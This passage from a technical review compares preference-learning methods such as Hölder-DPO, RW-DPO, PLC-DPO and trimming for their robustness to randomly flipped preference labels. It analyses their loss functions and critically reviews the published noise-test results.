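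Computing the integral exactly would therefore remove the protection against random flips. In the example from the two tables, the full loss gives flipped pairs 83% of the weight and learns 77% at every γ. At the default γ = 2, adding the missing term turns a symmetric loss into a calibrated one. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarse approximation as a limitation, but it accounts for much of the method's resistance to random flips in their experiments, so a more accurate estimate of B could make the results worse.

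The pseudo-spherical score has a similar two-outcome version. The loss on one pair is

−p^γ / [p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ)]^(γ/(1+γ)).

Because p/(1 − p) = e^g, this simplifies to

−σ((1 + γ)g)^(γ/(1+γ)).

The γ-divergence loss is, up to scale and an additive constant, the power loss with k = γ/(1 + γ) and β multiplied by 1 + γ. The increase in β exactly offsets the power loss's exaggeration of preferences, so the γ-divergence loss is calibrated. Full-dataset Dr. DPO has the same minimizer as the power loss, so when β′ is above 1 it fits the same policy as a γ-divergence loss with a smaller β. For example, Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 matches the γ-divergence loss with γ = 1 and half the β.

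No preference method from 2025 or 2026 seems to use the full density power loss, or the γ-divergence under that name, although an obscure one may exist. Several recent methods sound related but use a divergence for another purpose.

*Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) is named after the Hölder mean, a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric means. It uses this mean to combine the probability ratios of individual tokens in reinforcement learning and is unrelated to the Hölder divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence between the policy and the reference model, as f-DPO does. The change is meant to stop the probabilities of both responses from falling during training.

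*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses errors in preferences. Its method, DPO-PRO, considers all preference probabilities within a fixed χ² distance of the recorded one and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. This worst case shifts probability toward whichever label is less likely under the policy, which makes the policy more cautious, as label smoothing does. A redescending loss would instead give less weight to the unlikely label.

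*SquareχPO* (2025), a method for private and corrupted preference data, may come closest to using a density power loss, since its analysis draws on least-squares regression. Squared error on a predicted preference probability is the Brier score, which is the density power loss at γ = 1.

### Was Hölder-DPO the first redescending loss?

Fujisawa and colleagues present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property. They write that "no existing alignment methods satisfy this property", but prove this only for DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. They cite ROPO, whose loss is also not redescending, but do not analyze it.

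One counterexample is the exact noisy likelihood, which Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down in 2024. It is redescending for any assumed flip rate between zero and one half. Dr. DPO, also from 2024, is redescending when it averages over the full dataset. The sigmoid loss, which Nishimori and colleagues used for training in 2025, is also redescending.

The γ = 1 version of Hölder-DPO also has a precedent. In February 2024, Tang and colleagues included the Savage loss, which is (1 − p)² apart from the scale of the margin, among classification losses that would produce new preference losses. They gave it as an illustration and did not analyze its robustness.

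The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the proof. Fujisawa and colleagues may well be the first to derive influence functions for a range of DPO losses and to design a new loss around the redescending property. They also connect the property to an estimate of how many labels are wrong, which the earlier losses do not provide. But some preference losses already had the property before 2025, and the version of Hölder-DPO that resists random label flips in their experiments does so because it is symmetric.

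## Trimming and reweighting individual pairs

A bounded loss fixes in advance how much weight a pair gets at each margin. Other methods give each pair its own weight and revise it as the policy learns. Trimming, the simplest of these, assigns a weight of 1 to pairs it keeps in the dataset and 0 to pairs it removes.

### Trimming

Trimming alternates between two steps:

1. Fit the policy with DPO on the pairs currently kept.
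2. Compute the loss on every pair, including those dropped earlier, and drop a chosen share with the highest loss.

The DPO loss falls as the margin rises, so the second step drops the pairs whose labels conflict most with the policy. Neither step can raise the average loss on the kept pairs, so the procedure converges, but not always to the best policy.

Which pairs get trimmed depends on the first fit. In the earlier example, the policy has a single parameter θ, and the data has three clean pairs with margin θ and one flipped pair with margin −4θ. DPO on all four pairs gives θ = −0.11, where the flipped pair has the lowest loss. Trimming the highest-loss quarter of the data therefore drops a clean pair, and the next fit moves θ further in the wrong direction, to −0.24. If the procedure starts from any positive θ instead, it drops the flipped pair and then ranks all three clean pairs correctly.

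The user also has to choose what share of labels to drop, and the true flip rate is not always the right choice. Suppose annotators truly prefer one response 95% of the time on half of the pairs (the strong pairs) and 60% of the time on the other half (the weak pairs), and 20% of labels are then flipped at random. After the flips, 23% of labels on the strong pairs and 44% on the weak pairs go against the majority. Dropping the 20% of all labels with the highest loss removes every dissenting label on the strong pairs and then some of those on the weak pairs. The policy learns preferences of 100% and 67% instead of the true 95% and 60%. About a sixth of the labels dropped from the strong pairs were unflipped labels from annotators who really preferred the other response.

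Trimming does the most harm when no preference labels are flipped. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences with a linear model and measured the distance between the fitted and true parameters, divided by the length of the true parameter vector. Without flipped labels, the error was 0.72 for trimming and 0.16 for DPO. With 20% of labels flipped at random, trimming did better, with an error of 0.30 against 0.56 for DPO. They chose the share of pairs to drop by testing several values on clean validation labels, but apparently did not test zero.

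### Winsorizing

In statistics, winsorizing pulls extreme values back toward a threshold instead of deleting them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, apply this to the losses in each training batch. The threshold τ is a quantile of the batch, and a loss ℓ above it becomes

(1 − h)ℓ + hτ,

where h lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for losses further above the threshold. If τ and h count as constants during the update, the pair keeps a fraction 1 − h of its gradient. With h = 1/2, a pair at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.98. With h = 1, the loss is constant and the pair has no gradient at all, just as in trimming. The method caps a pair's influence only because it stops short of a full cap.

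Before capping, wDPO partly corrects the labels that conflict most with the policy's margins. It gives each such pair the cDPO loss with its own smoothing rate v, so the gradient weight becomes σ(−g) − v. At a margin of g = −4, fully reversing the label (v = 1) changes the weight from 0.98 to −0.02. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from removing the gradient toward the wrong label. The gradient toward the reversed label is tiny because the margin already matches that label.

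A budget limits the average v in each batch. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the total correction equals the budget regardless of how many labels in the batch are wrong, so the budget is much like the share of pairs dropped in trimming. They leave the labels unchanged for the first 30% of training because early margins are unreliable.

They use capping because, late in a DPO run on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 30% of the pairs supplied over half of what they call the gradient energy. They attribute this to reversed labels and ambiguous comparisons. Ambiguity can explain it only late in training, since a pair with a margin near zero has a weight of one half, which stands out only when the policy fits most other pairs well. In a revised version of the paper, which calls the method CompassDPO, capping alone improved results more than label correction alone.

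### RW-DPO's reliability weights

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and puts it inside the likelihood. The probability of the recorded label is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

At w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2, the probability is one half for every policy, so the pair has no effect. At w = 0, training uses the reversed label. The formula is the exact likelihood of the observed labels when each pair's label is flipped with probability 1 − w. FA-DPO predicts that probability from features such as length, whereas RW-DPO estimates each pair's weight separately.

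Estimating a separate weight from each single label would fail without some restriction. The likelihood is highest at w = 1 if p is above one half and at w = 0 if p is below it. The loss would become −log max(p, 1 − p), and the policy could never learn from a label it contradicts. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for departing from full reliability. With u = −log w, the penalty is

- λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ
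- aλ²/2 for larger u.

Statisticians call this the minimax concave penalty. Its slope is λ at u = 0, so a mild contradiction leaves the weight at exactly 1. The slope then falls to zero, which keeps the penalty for complete reversal finite. With a constant slope it would be infinite, because u goes to infinity as w goes to zero.

As the policy grows more confident, all its margins grow, and a fixed penalty would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO avoids this by dividing each margin g by ŝ, which is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the margins. A few extreme values cannot distort this measure of spread. RW-DPO does not subtract the average, so a negative standardized margin z = g/ŝ still means that the policy contradicts the label.

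The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fit the policy with DPO and set every w to 1.
2. Compute z for every pair.
3. Set w = 1 if z is zero or positive. Otherwise compute the slope of the penalty at the current weight, b = max(0, λ + (log w)/a), and set w to the smaller of 1 and [b/(1 + b)] / (1 − e^z).
4. Refit the policy with these weights, using the unstandardized margins, and return to step 2.

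The cut c and the saturation weight e^(−aλ), where λ = e^c − 1, control the result. The first update lowers a pair's weight only if the policy contradicts its label by more than c units of ŝ. If the weight falls to e^(−aλ), the slope b reaches zero and the pair gets w = 0 at the next update.

With c = 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and a fixed policy, a pair at z = −0.5 keeps its full weight. The weight of a pair at z = −1.5 drops to 0.81 and then settles at 0.71. At z = −3, the weight falls to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 over six updates, and the seventh update reverses the pair. The weight falls in stages because each reduction lowers the slope of the penalty, so the next reduction adds less penalty.

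### What the consistency theorem covers

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can find flipped pairs even when they remain a fixed share of a growing dataset. They contrast this with R3M, a related method that adds a penalized shift to each pair, whose theory requires the share of flips to shrink toward zero. The RW-DPO theorem assumes that

- the margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features
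- each label is either fully reliable or reversed
- typical true margins grow faster than log n, where n is the number of pairs
- the cut c shrinks toward zero
- the starting fit points in the right direction, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

Then, after any fixed number of passes, the direction of the fitted parameters converges to the true direction. The share of flips left unflagged and the share of clean pairs wrongly flagged both go to zero. The flips may depend on the features in any way that leaves the starting fit intact.

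The growing margins are necessary because a single label gives little information about a close comparison. They are also much larger than those in ordinary preference data. With 100,000 pairs, log n is 11.5, and at a margin of that size an unflipped label would favor the worse response about once in 100,000 times.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. The bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each pass, so the theorem shows that the alternation preserves a good start, but not that it improves one. Random flips don't change DPO's direction if the features are distributed symmetrically. But suppose the correct label depends on accuracy, and annotators choose the longer response whenever accuracy and length favor different responses. The recorded labels then always favor the longer response, even if the two criteria conflict on only 20% of pairs. DPO learns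 to prefer longer responses and contradicts hardly any labels, so RW-DPO corrects almost nothing.

Even a good starting point ensures only that the direction of the preferences is right, not their strength. Obvious comparisons produce the same labels whether preferences are strong or very strong. Only close calls provide information about strength, but a flipped label on a close call looks like ordinary disagreement.

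The theorem does not apply to Luo and colleagues' language-model experiments, which trained a nonlinear policy in small batches and used a cut of 0.85 with a saturation weight of 0.005. At that cut, RW-DPO can reverse labels only if the saturation weight exceeds 0.173. At 0.005, the weight of even the most contradicted pair stops at about 0.54, so its gradient weight under the likelihood is at most 0.04. RW-DPO therefore behaved like soft trimming and reversed no labels.

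This caution was justified. With 20% random flips, RW-DPO flagged 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% of the clean ones. Because clean pairs were four times as common, only about 40% of the flagged pairs were flipped. Reversing all of them would have raised the flip rate from 20% to 23%, while dropping them would have lowered it to about 16%.

### PLC-DPO and RE-PO

Posterior Label Correction DPO (PLC-DPO) adds a third possibility, the tie. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, published in August, compute a standardized margin z and turn it into three scores:

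- clean: log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- flipped: log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- tied: log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The π terms are initial preferences for each state, and the two temperatures τ set how quickly the scores respond to evidence. A softmax over the scores gives three weights, which mix three losses: ℓ(g) for clean pairs, ℓ(−g) for flipped pairs and log(1 + e^|g|) for ties. The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero. With equal initial preferences, a tie can never get the largest weight, because its score falls as |z| grows while the score for clean or flipped rises.

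PLC-DPO starts with plain DPO and gradually blends in the mixed loss. The loss stays close to DPO for pairs with three nearly equal weights and applies more correction to pairs with one dominant weight. Cho and colleagues block gradients through the weights so that the policy cannot reduce its loss by reclassifying a pair.

Unlike RW-DPO, PLC-DPO subtracts the running average of the margins before dividing by their standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are both 2, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets z = −0.75. PLC-DPO treats this as evidence that the label is flipped, even though the policy agrees with the label. If the margins are distributed symmetrically, about half of all pairs will have a negative z, however few are mislabeled.

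RE-PO works with only two states. Cho and colleagues describe it as weighting the recorded and the reversed label by a posterior in the style of expectation–maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. In its usual form with one flip rate ε, the expectation step computes the probability that the recorded label is correct,

r = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

and the maximization step trains on rℓ(g) + (1 − r)ℓ(−g) with r held fixed. The average of 1 − r over the dataset gives a new estimate of ε.

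The gradient weight of this loss is r − p, which equals the weight of the exact noisy likelihood. If the algorithm recomputes r before every gradient step, EM with a shared ε follows the same path as training on that likelihood directly. Its updates are then the same as those of a fixed redescending loss, even though it appears to correct labels one at a time. EM adds a way to estimate ε, but it is often impossible to tell flipped labels from genuine disagreement using the data alone.

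### Learned weights and token weights

Qu and colleagues turn their two-level procedure into PACMR-DPO, which needs no clean labels. A small neural network takes a pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, a and b. PACMR-DPO then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by σ(ag + b). Because this factor lies between 0 and 1, the method can reduce a label's influence to almost nothing but cannot reverse the label.

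The outer level trains the network to produce weights that keep the policy's preference the same when the prompt is translated from English into Chinese and back, with both responses unchanged. The exact calculation would need second derivatives of a language model's loss, so Qu and colleagues approximate them from gradients at two slightly shifted settings of the parameters.

Consistency is a weak substitute for the clean preferences that the proof requires, because a policy that always prefers the longer response also gives the same answer however the prompt is reworded.

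*PORT* weights tokens instead of whole pairs. It starts from a bound on how far flipped preference labels can move the gradient. The token weight that minimizes this bound is proportional to exp(−λη‖∇δ‖), where η is the pair's flip probability, δ is the token position's contribution to the margin before it is multiplied by β, and λ sets the strength of the reweighting. Since η is unknown and the gradient norm takes a lot of compute to calculate, the method instead ranks the log-probabilities of all tokens in the batch. It then reduces the weight at positions where the rejected response's token ranks far above the preferred response's token.

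The analysis assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but with this substitute, a swap reverses the sign of the gap in rank. The method also matches tokens by position, although tokens at the same position in the two responses may be unrelated.

### Finding clear-cut flips

Luo and colleagues tested how well several methods find flipped labels when the flips are easy to see. They simulated 2,000 or 8,000 pairs with a linear model and flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. Annotators agree on about 97% or more of such pairs. The last column shows the error in the fitted direction as an angle in degrees.

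| Method | Flips flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that were flips | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 5.4° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 5.3° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 6.4° |
| Exact noisy likelihood | – | – | – | 5.3° |
| DPO | – | – | – | 8.6° |
| Training on correct labels | – | – | – | 4.5° |

RW-DPO hardly differs from trimming, but it adapts better when there are few flips to remove. In the simulation without flips, its error was 0.18, compared with 0.72 for trimming. PLC-DPO's low precision probably comes partly from subtracting the average margin. PLC-DPO also makes no explicit decision about any pair, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged when "flipped" had the largest weight.

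Fitting the exact noisy likelihood recovered the direction just as well without identifying any flipped labels, so weighting each pair separately helped to locate the errors but not to rank responses.

These results depend on clean labels for tuning, which made up a fifth of the data, and on how obvious the flips are. When Luo and colleagues allowed flips at true margins as small as 1.5, RW-DPO flagged 70% of them at 83% precision.

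### When an early mistake reinforces itself

Reversing flipped labels has only a limited advantage over trimming those pairs. If 20% of the labels are flipped, perfect trimming keeps 80% of the data, which raises the sampling error by about 12% compared with correcting every flip. Reversing a correct label by mistake can do more damage than trimming that pair.

Suppose 70% of the labels on some type of question favor response A, and A really is better. The policy has learned from other questions to favor B, so A's margin over B is −1. Suppose also that this margin is extreme enough, compared with the others, for the per-pair methods to act on every label for A. The table shows the average push toward A.

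| Treatment of the labels for A | Average push toward A |
|---|---|
| DPO | +0.43 |
| Exact noisy likelihood, ε = 0.2 | +0.17 |
| Sigmoid loss | +0.08 |
| RW-DPO with w = 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Trimming | −0.08 |
| Reversal | −0.27 |

The sigmoid loss corrects the mistake slowly, while trimming and reversal make it worse. As the policy moves toward B, it contradicts the labels for A more strongly, so those labels look even more like errors. A fixed loss can have the same problem if it redescends steeply enough, as the power loss does with k = 2, but the sigmoid loss and the exact likelihood don't have this problem here.

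Training with plain DPO before applying any correction reduces this risk but does not remove it. RW-DPO's language-model runs used the first 7% of updates for this warm-up, compared with 30% in wDPO. The margins are not yet informative if the warm-up is too short, but the policy may memorize flipped labels if it is too long. Once the policy agrees with a wrong label, RW-DPO can no longer use the size of the margin to flag that label as suspect.

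## Test results with randomly flipped labels

Researchers usually test robust losses by randomly flipping a known share of the labels in a preference dataset. They then train copies of one starting model on that dataset, each with a different loss. A reward model or classifier can score the trained models' responses, or a language model can judge them against responses from another source. Some researchers also check how often the trained model's margins agree with held-out labels.

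The design goes back at least to the early work on rDPO. Four more recent studies supply most of the current evidence.

| Study | Model | Training data | Flip rates | Repeats | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa and colleagues | GPT2-large | IMDb, 10,000 pairs | 10–40% | 10 | sentiment classifier |
| same | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Phi-2 | Golden HH, 42,500 pairs | 0–40% | 10 | GPT-4 |
| same | Ministral-8B, NeMo-12B | OASST1, 18,000 messages | 40% | none reported | GPT-4 |
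| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, 20,000 pairs each | 0–40% | 10 sets of responses | GPT-4o-mini |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback, 19,852 pairs | 0–30% | 3 | Skywork reward model |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | UltraFeedback, Nectar, ORPO-mix | 0–30% | none for the noise tests | Skywork reward model |

The four teams' win rates are not directly comparable because the opponents differ. Fujisawa's and Nishimori's teams compare each model's responses with those in the dataset. Luo's team compares them with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means that a method has fully made up for the flips. Cho's team runs one test against a DPO model trained on clean labels and another against one trained on the same flipped labels as the method. In the second test, a method's win rate can rise simply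 because DPO gets worse.

### Hölder-DPO

In the IMDb task, the correct preferences are known because a sentiment classifier ranks the continuations. Fujisawa and colleagues gave GPT2-large the first 20 tokens of each film review, sampled four continuations, and kept only pairs whose classifier scores differed by more than 0.1. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 had a higher average score than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its score fell only slightly as the rate rose. The other methods stopped improving early in training.

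They also varied the exponent γ at a flip rate of 40%. The average score was 0.898 at γ = 1 and 0.942 at γ = 2, then stayed between 0.945 and 0.956 for γ = 4, 6 and 8. The largest increase was from γ = 1, where the loss in the code is the Brier score, which fits the labels as recorded, to γ = 2, where the loss is symmetric. We would expect this if symmetry provides the protection against flipped labels, but the five averages have no error margins.

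The task suits a symmetric loss because a classifier decides every label and the filter removes pairs that are nearly tied. A symmetric loss would exaggerate the strength of the preference in those pairs.

Golden HH is a cleaned version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. Hölder-DPO again had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to beat GPT-4's responses more than half the time. However, the two responses in each pair are easy to tell apart, and GPT-4 was also the judge and may favor its own style.

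The largest models in these tests learned from OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40% of labels flipped.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| rDPO | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.631 | 0.647 |

Hölder-DPO leads DPO by about 5 points on both models. To save memory, Fujisawa's team compressed the models and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. They report no error margins here, so it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point lead over Dr. DPO a second run would reproduce.

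All of these results come from the method's inventors. Luo and colleagues discuss Hölder-DPO but leave it out of their main comparison, and neither Cho and colleagues nor Nishimori and colleagues test it. However, its loss at γ = 2 belongs to the symmetric family, and Nishimori and colleagues' tests of two other members of that family provide some indirect support.

### The sigmoid and ramp losses

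Nishimori and colleagues trained for one epoch with β = 0.1 and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used ROPO's loss without its filtering and rejection sampling. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training data | Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
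| HH-RLHF | 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in every row. With 40% of labels flipped, it leads by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback, close to Hölder-DPO's lead on OASST1, and by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF. More than half of each lead is already present without any added flips (3.0 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on HH-RLHF). The original labels may contain enough errors to explain this, or the loss may help for another reason, such as moving the policy further from the reference model.

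The ten repeats are ten sets of responses, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The significance tests therefore show whether one trained model reliably beats another, but not whether the result would hold with a different training seed.

The appendix misprints the losses for two baselines, cDPO and rDPO. The two weights in the cDPO loss are swapped. With no flips, that formula would train on completely reversed labels, so cDPO's score of 84.3% shows that the code didn't use it. The printed rDPO loss has a minus sign instead of a plus sign before its second logarithm, which makes it a rescaled cDPO loss. The results don't rule out the same error in the code, although rDPO scored about a point higher than cDPO on UltraFeedback.

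### RW-DPO and PLC-DPO

Luo and colleagues used PLC-DPO's training recipe and evaluation code. They trained with LoRA and β = 0.01 for two epochs and scored responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column shows the average over the three nonzero flip rates.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
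| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO score about the same, and neither score falls as the flip rate rises. The spread over three seeds is about one or two points for most entries and 2.9 points for RW-DPO at a 30% flip rate, so the apparent rise in RW-DPO's score is weak evidence of a real improvement.

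The results were very different after one epoch, when RW-DPO and PLC-DPO scored about 39% and the other methods scored between 29.3% and 30.4%. The two methods still led, but both scored well below DPO trained on clean labels for the same time. Luo's team attribute the improvement in the second epoch to sharper margins. Slower learning may also contribute, since randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the average gradient at the start of training to 40% of its size with clean labels.

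Cho and colleagues ran their own noise test with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for one epoch on about 64,000 pairs. They scored it on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, again using DPO trained on clean labels as the comparison.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO (full method) | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
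| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points. PLC-DPO leads ROPO by four to nine prompts. Both methods score higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, which is more likely due to chance than to a benefit from wrong labels.

A second test used the 7-billion-parameter model and two other datasets. The comparison was against DPO trained on the same labels, and the scores are averages over three benchmarks.

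| Training data | Flip rate | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 0% | 46.2 | 46.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar | 20% | 51.8 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar | 30% | 54.3 | 55.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix | 0% | 50.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 50.6 | 49.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 51.9 | 49.8 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO ties with ROPO on Nectar and loses to it on ORPO-mix, so its lead in the Vicuna test does not hold in every setting. Both methods clearly beat DPO once 30% of labels are flipped.

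After one epoch on flipped labels, PLC-DPO scores 39% in the study by Luo's team and 62% to 71% in the one by Cho's team. The amount of training explains part of this difference. At the batch size of 64 that Cho's team used, one epoch takes about 1,000 updates on 64,000 pairs but about 310 on 19,852 pairs. The test prompts also matter. On clean labels, Cho's team measured 66.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Vicuna prompts and 52.5% on UltraFeedback prompts, which is close to the 53.8% that Luo's team found after two epochs.

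### Label smoothing and rDPO compared with DPO

Label smoothing (cDPO) did not help against random flips in either study that reports figures for it. In Luo's tests, cDPO scored 2.0, 5.1 and 4.6 points below DPO at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In Nishimori's tests, it scored 1.1 to 1.6 points below DPO on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, it scored about a point below DPO until the flip rate reached 40%, where the two were level. These results fit the calculation that smoothing further weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened. Both teams set the smoothing rate to the true flip rate, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage. cDPO becomes DPO at a smoothing rate of zero, so tuning the rate on reliable validation data should have prevented most of the loss.

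The evidence on rDPO is mixed. When given the true flip rate, it beat DPO by 3.5 to 5.5 points in Luo's tests. In Nishimori's tests, it was within half a point of DPO at every flip rate on both datasets. In the third study, on OASST1, it was slightly worse than DPO with both models. The three studies differ in β, number of epochs, model and judge, so it is not yet clear which of these determines whether the correction helps.

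Cho and colleagues also include a baseline called rDPO, which mostly does worse than DPO under added noise. They cite a 2024 paper by Ryan Park and colleagues on response length in DPO for it, not the paper that introduced robust DPO. The baseline may therefore be a different method, so its scores are weak evidence about robust DPO's noise correction.

Flipped labels hurt DPO much more in some studies than in others. In Luo's tests, DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped has a 34.5% win rate against DPO trained on clean labels. Nishimori's figures can be roughly compared with this by assuming that a judge's choices between models follow the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback falls from 60.3% to 57.0%, which would correspond to a win rate of about 47% against the clean-label model. On HH-RLHF it would be about 45%. The different judges may account for part of the gap between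 the studies. A reward model picks the response with the higher score however small the difference, so a slight but consistent decline in quality can produce a lopsided win rate.

The choice of β may matter too. Luo's and Cho's teams set it to 0.01, and the other two teams set it to 0.1. A margin of 1 requires a log-ratio gap of 100 at the smaller value and 10 at the larger. As long as margins stay near zero, a loss that depends only on the raw margin gives flipped and clean pairs nearly equal weight, and its updates point in much the same direction as DPO's. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO divide the margins by their spread before evaluating them, so a small β affects these methods less. The difference in β could help explain why Dr. DPO, whose default setting is close to the sigmoid loss, declined in Cho's test while the sigmoid loss held up in Nishimori's. None of the four teams tested this by varying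 β and the flip rate together.

### The cost on clean labels

Ideally, a robust method should not reduce performance when there are no wrong labels to correct. The sigmoid loss, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO all scored higher than DPO on UltraFeedback without added flips. Cho and colleagues report the broadest comparison, giving average win rates against DPO trained on the same unaltered data. They tested three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on most datasets and one on ORPO-mix.

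| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |

Dr. DPO and RE-PO perform similarly to DPO. ROPO does well on UltraFeedback but loses about two thirds of its comparisons on Nectar, where it wins 69% when 30% of the labels are flipped. This makes ROPO a large risk for someone who doesn't know how noisy their dataset is. PLC-DPO shows no average loss on any of the four datasets, although it loses on some individual benchmarks.

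cDPO has a moderate cost. In the same team's main comparison on clean UltraFeedback, its win rate averages about 46% over seven benchmarks for each of three models.

PLC-DPO's 74.3% on HH-Golden also shows how much the result depends on the opposing model. With Mistral-7B, PLC-DPO won 99.4% of comparisons against DPO on HH-RLHF prompts after training on that dataset. Such a one-sided result suggests that the DPO model had broken down. Avoiding such a breakdown is valuable, but it doesn't show that PLC-DPO resists wrong labels.

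### Beating DPO trained on clean labels

A method that only undid the added flips would reach 50% in Luo's tests. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO reach about 54%, and they exceed 50% even with no added flips, so something besides correcting the flips must be raising their scores.

Errors in the original labels are one possible explanation for these results. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and Cho and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model disagrees with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs. If Skywork is right in those cases, about 23% of the labels in the "clean" dataset are already wrong, and flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 39%. The 30% given to cDPO and rDPO as the true flip rate would then count only the added flips.

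But Skywork is also the judge in both studies. PLC-DPO tends to treat labels that conflict with Skywork's ratings as unreliable, so it moves the policy toward responses that Skywork rates highly. This raises PLC-DPO's score whether those ratings are correct or just peculiar to Skywork. Cho's team partly checked this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses from their 7-billion-parameter model trained on clean labels. PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna fell from 76.9% to 61.3%, and ROPO's from 71.9% to 55.0%. Both still beat DPO, but by less than half the original margin. The team did not report results from a second judge for the noise tests.

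The methods' ability to find flipped pairs does not seem to explain their scores. Luo and colleagues measured where PLC-DPO places weight on the reversed label in the final model. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of that weight, as they would if it were placed at random. RW-DPO targeted the flipped pairs more accurately but achieved the same win rate. Both methods slightly reduced accuracy on clean preference pairs, so measuring accuracy alone could have led to a less favorable conclusion.

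Reversing labels helps PLC-DPO in some way. When Cho's team removed that option and trained on labels without added flips, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Rescaling DPO's margins without any correction gave 51.2%, so a change of scale alone does not explain the gain. However, these are single runs, and one of the four benchmarks is Vicuna.

### Seeds, settings and model size

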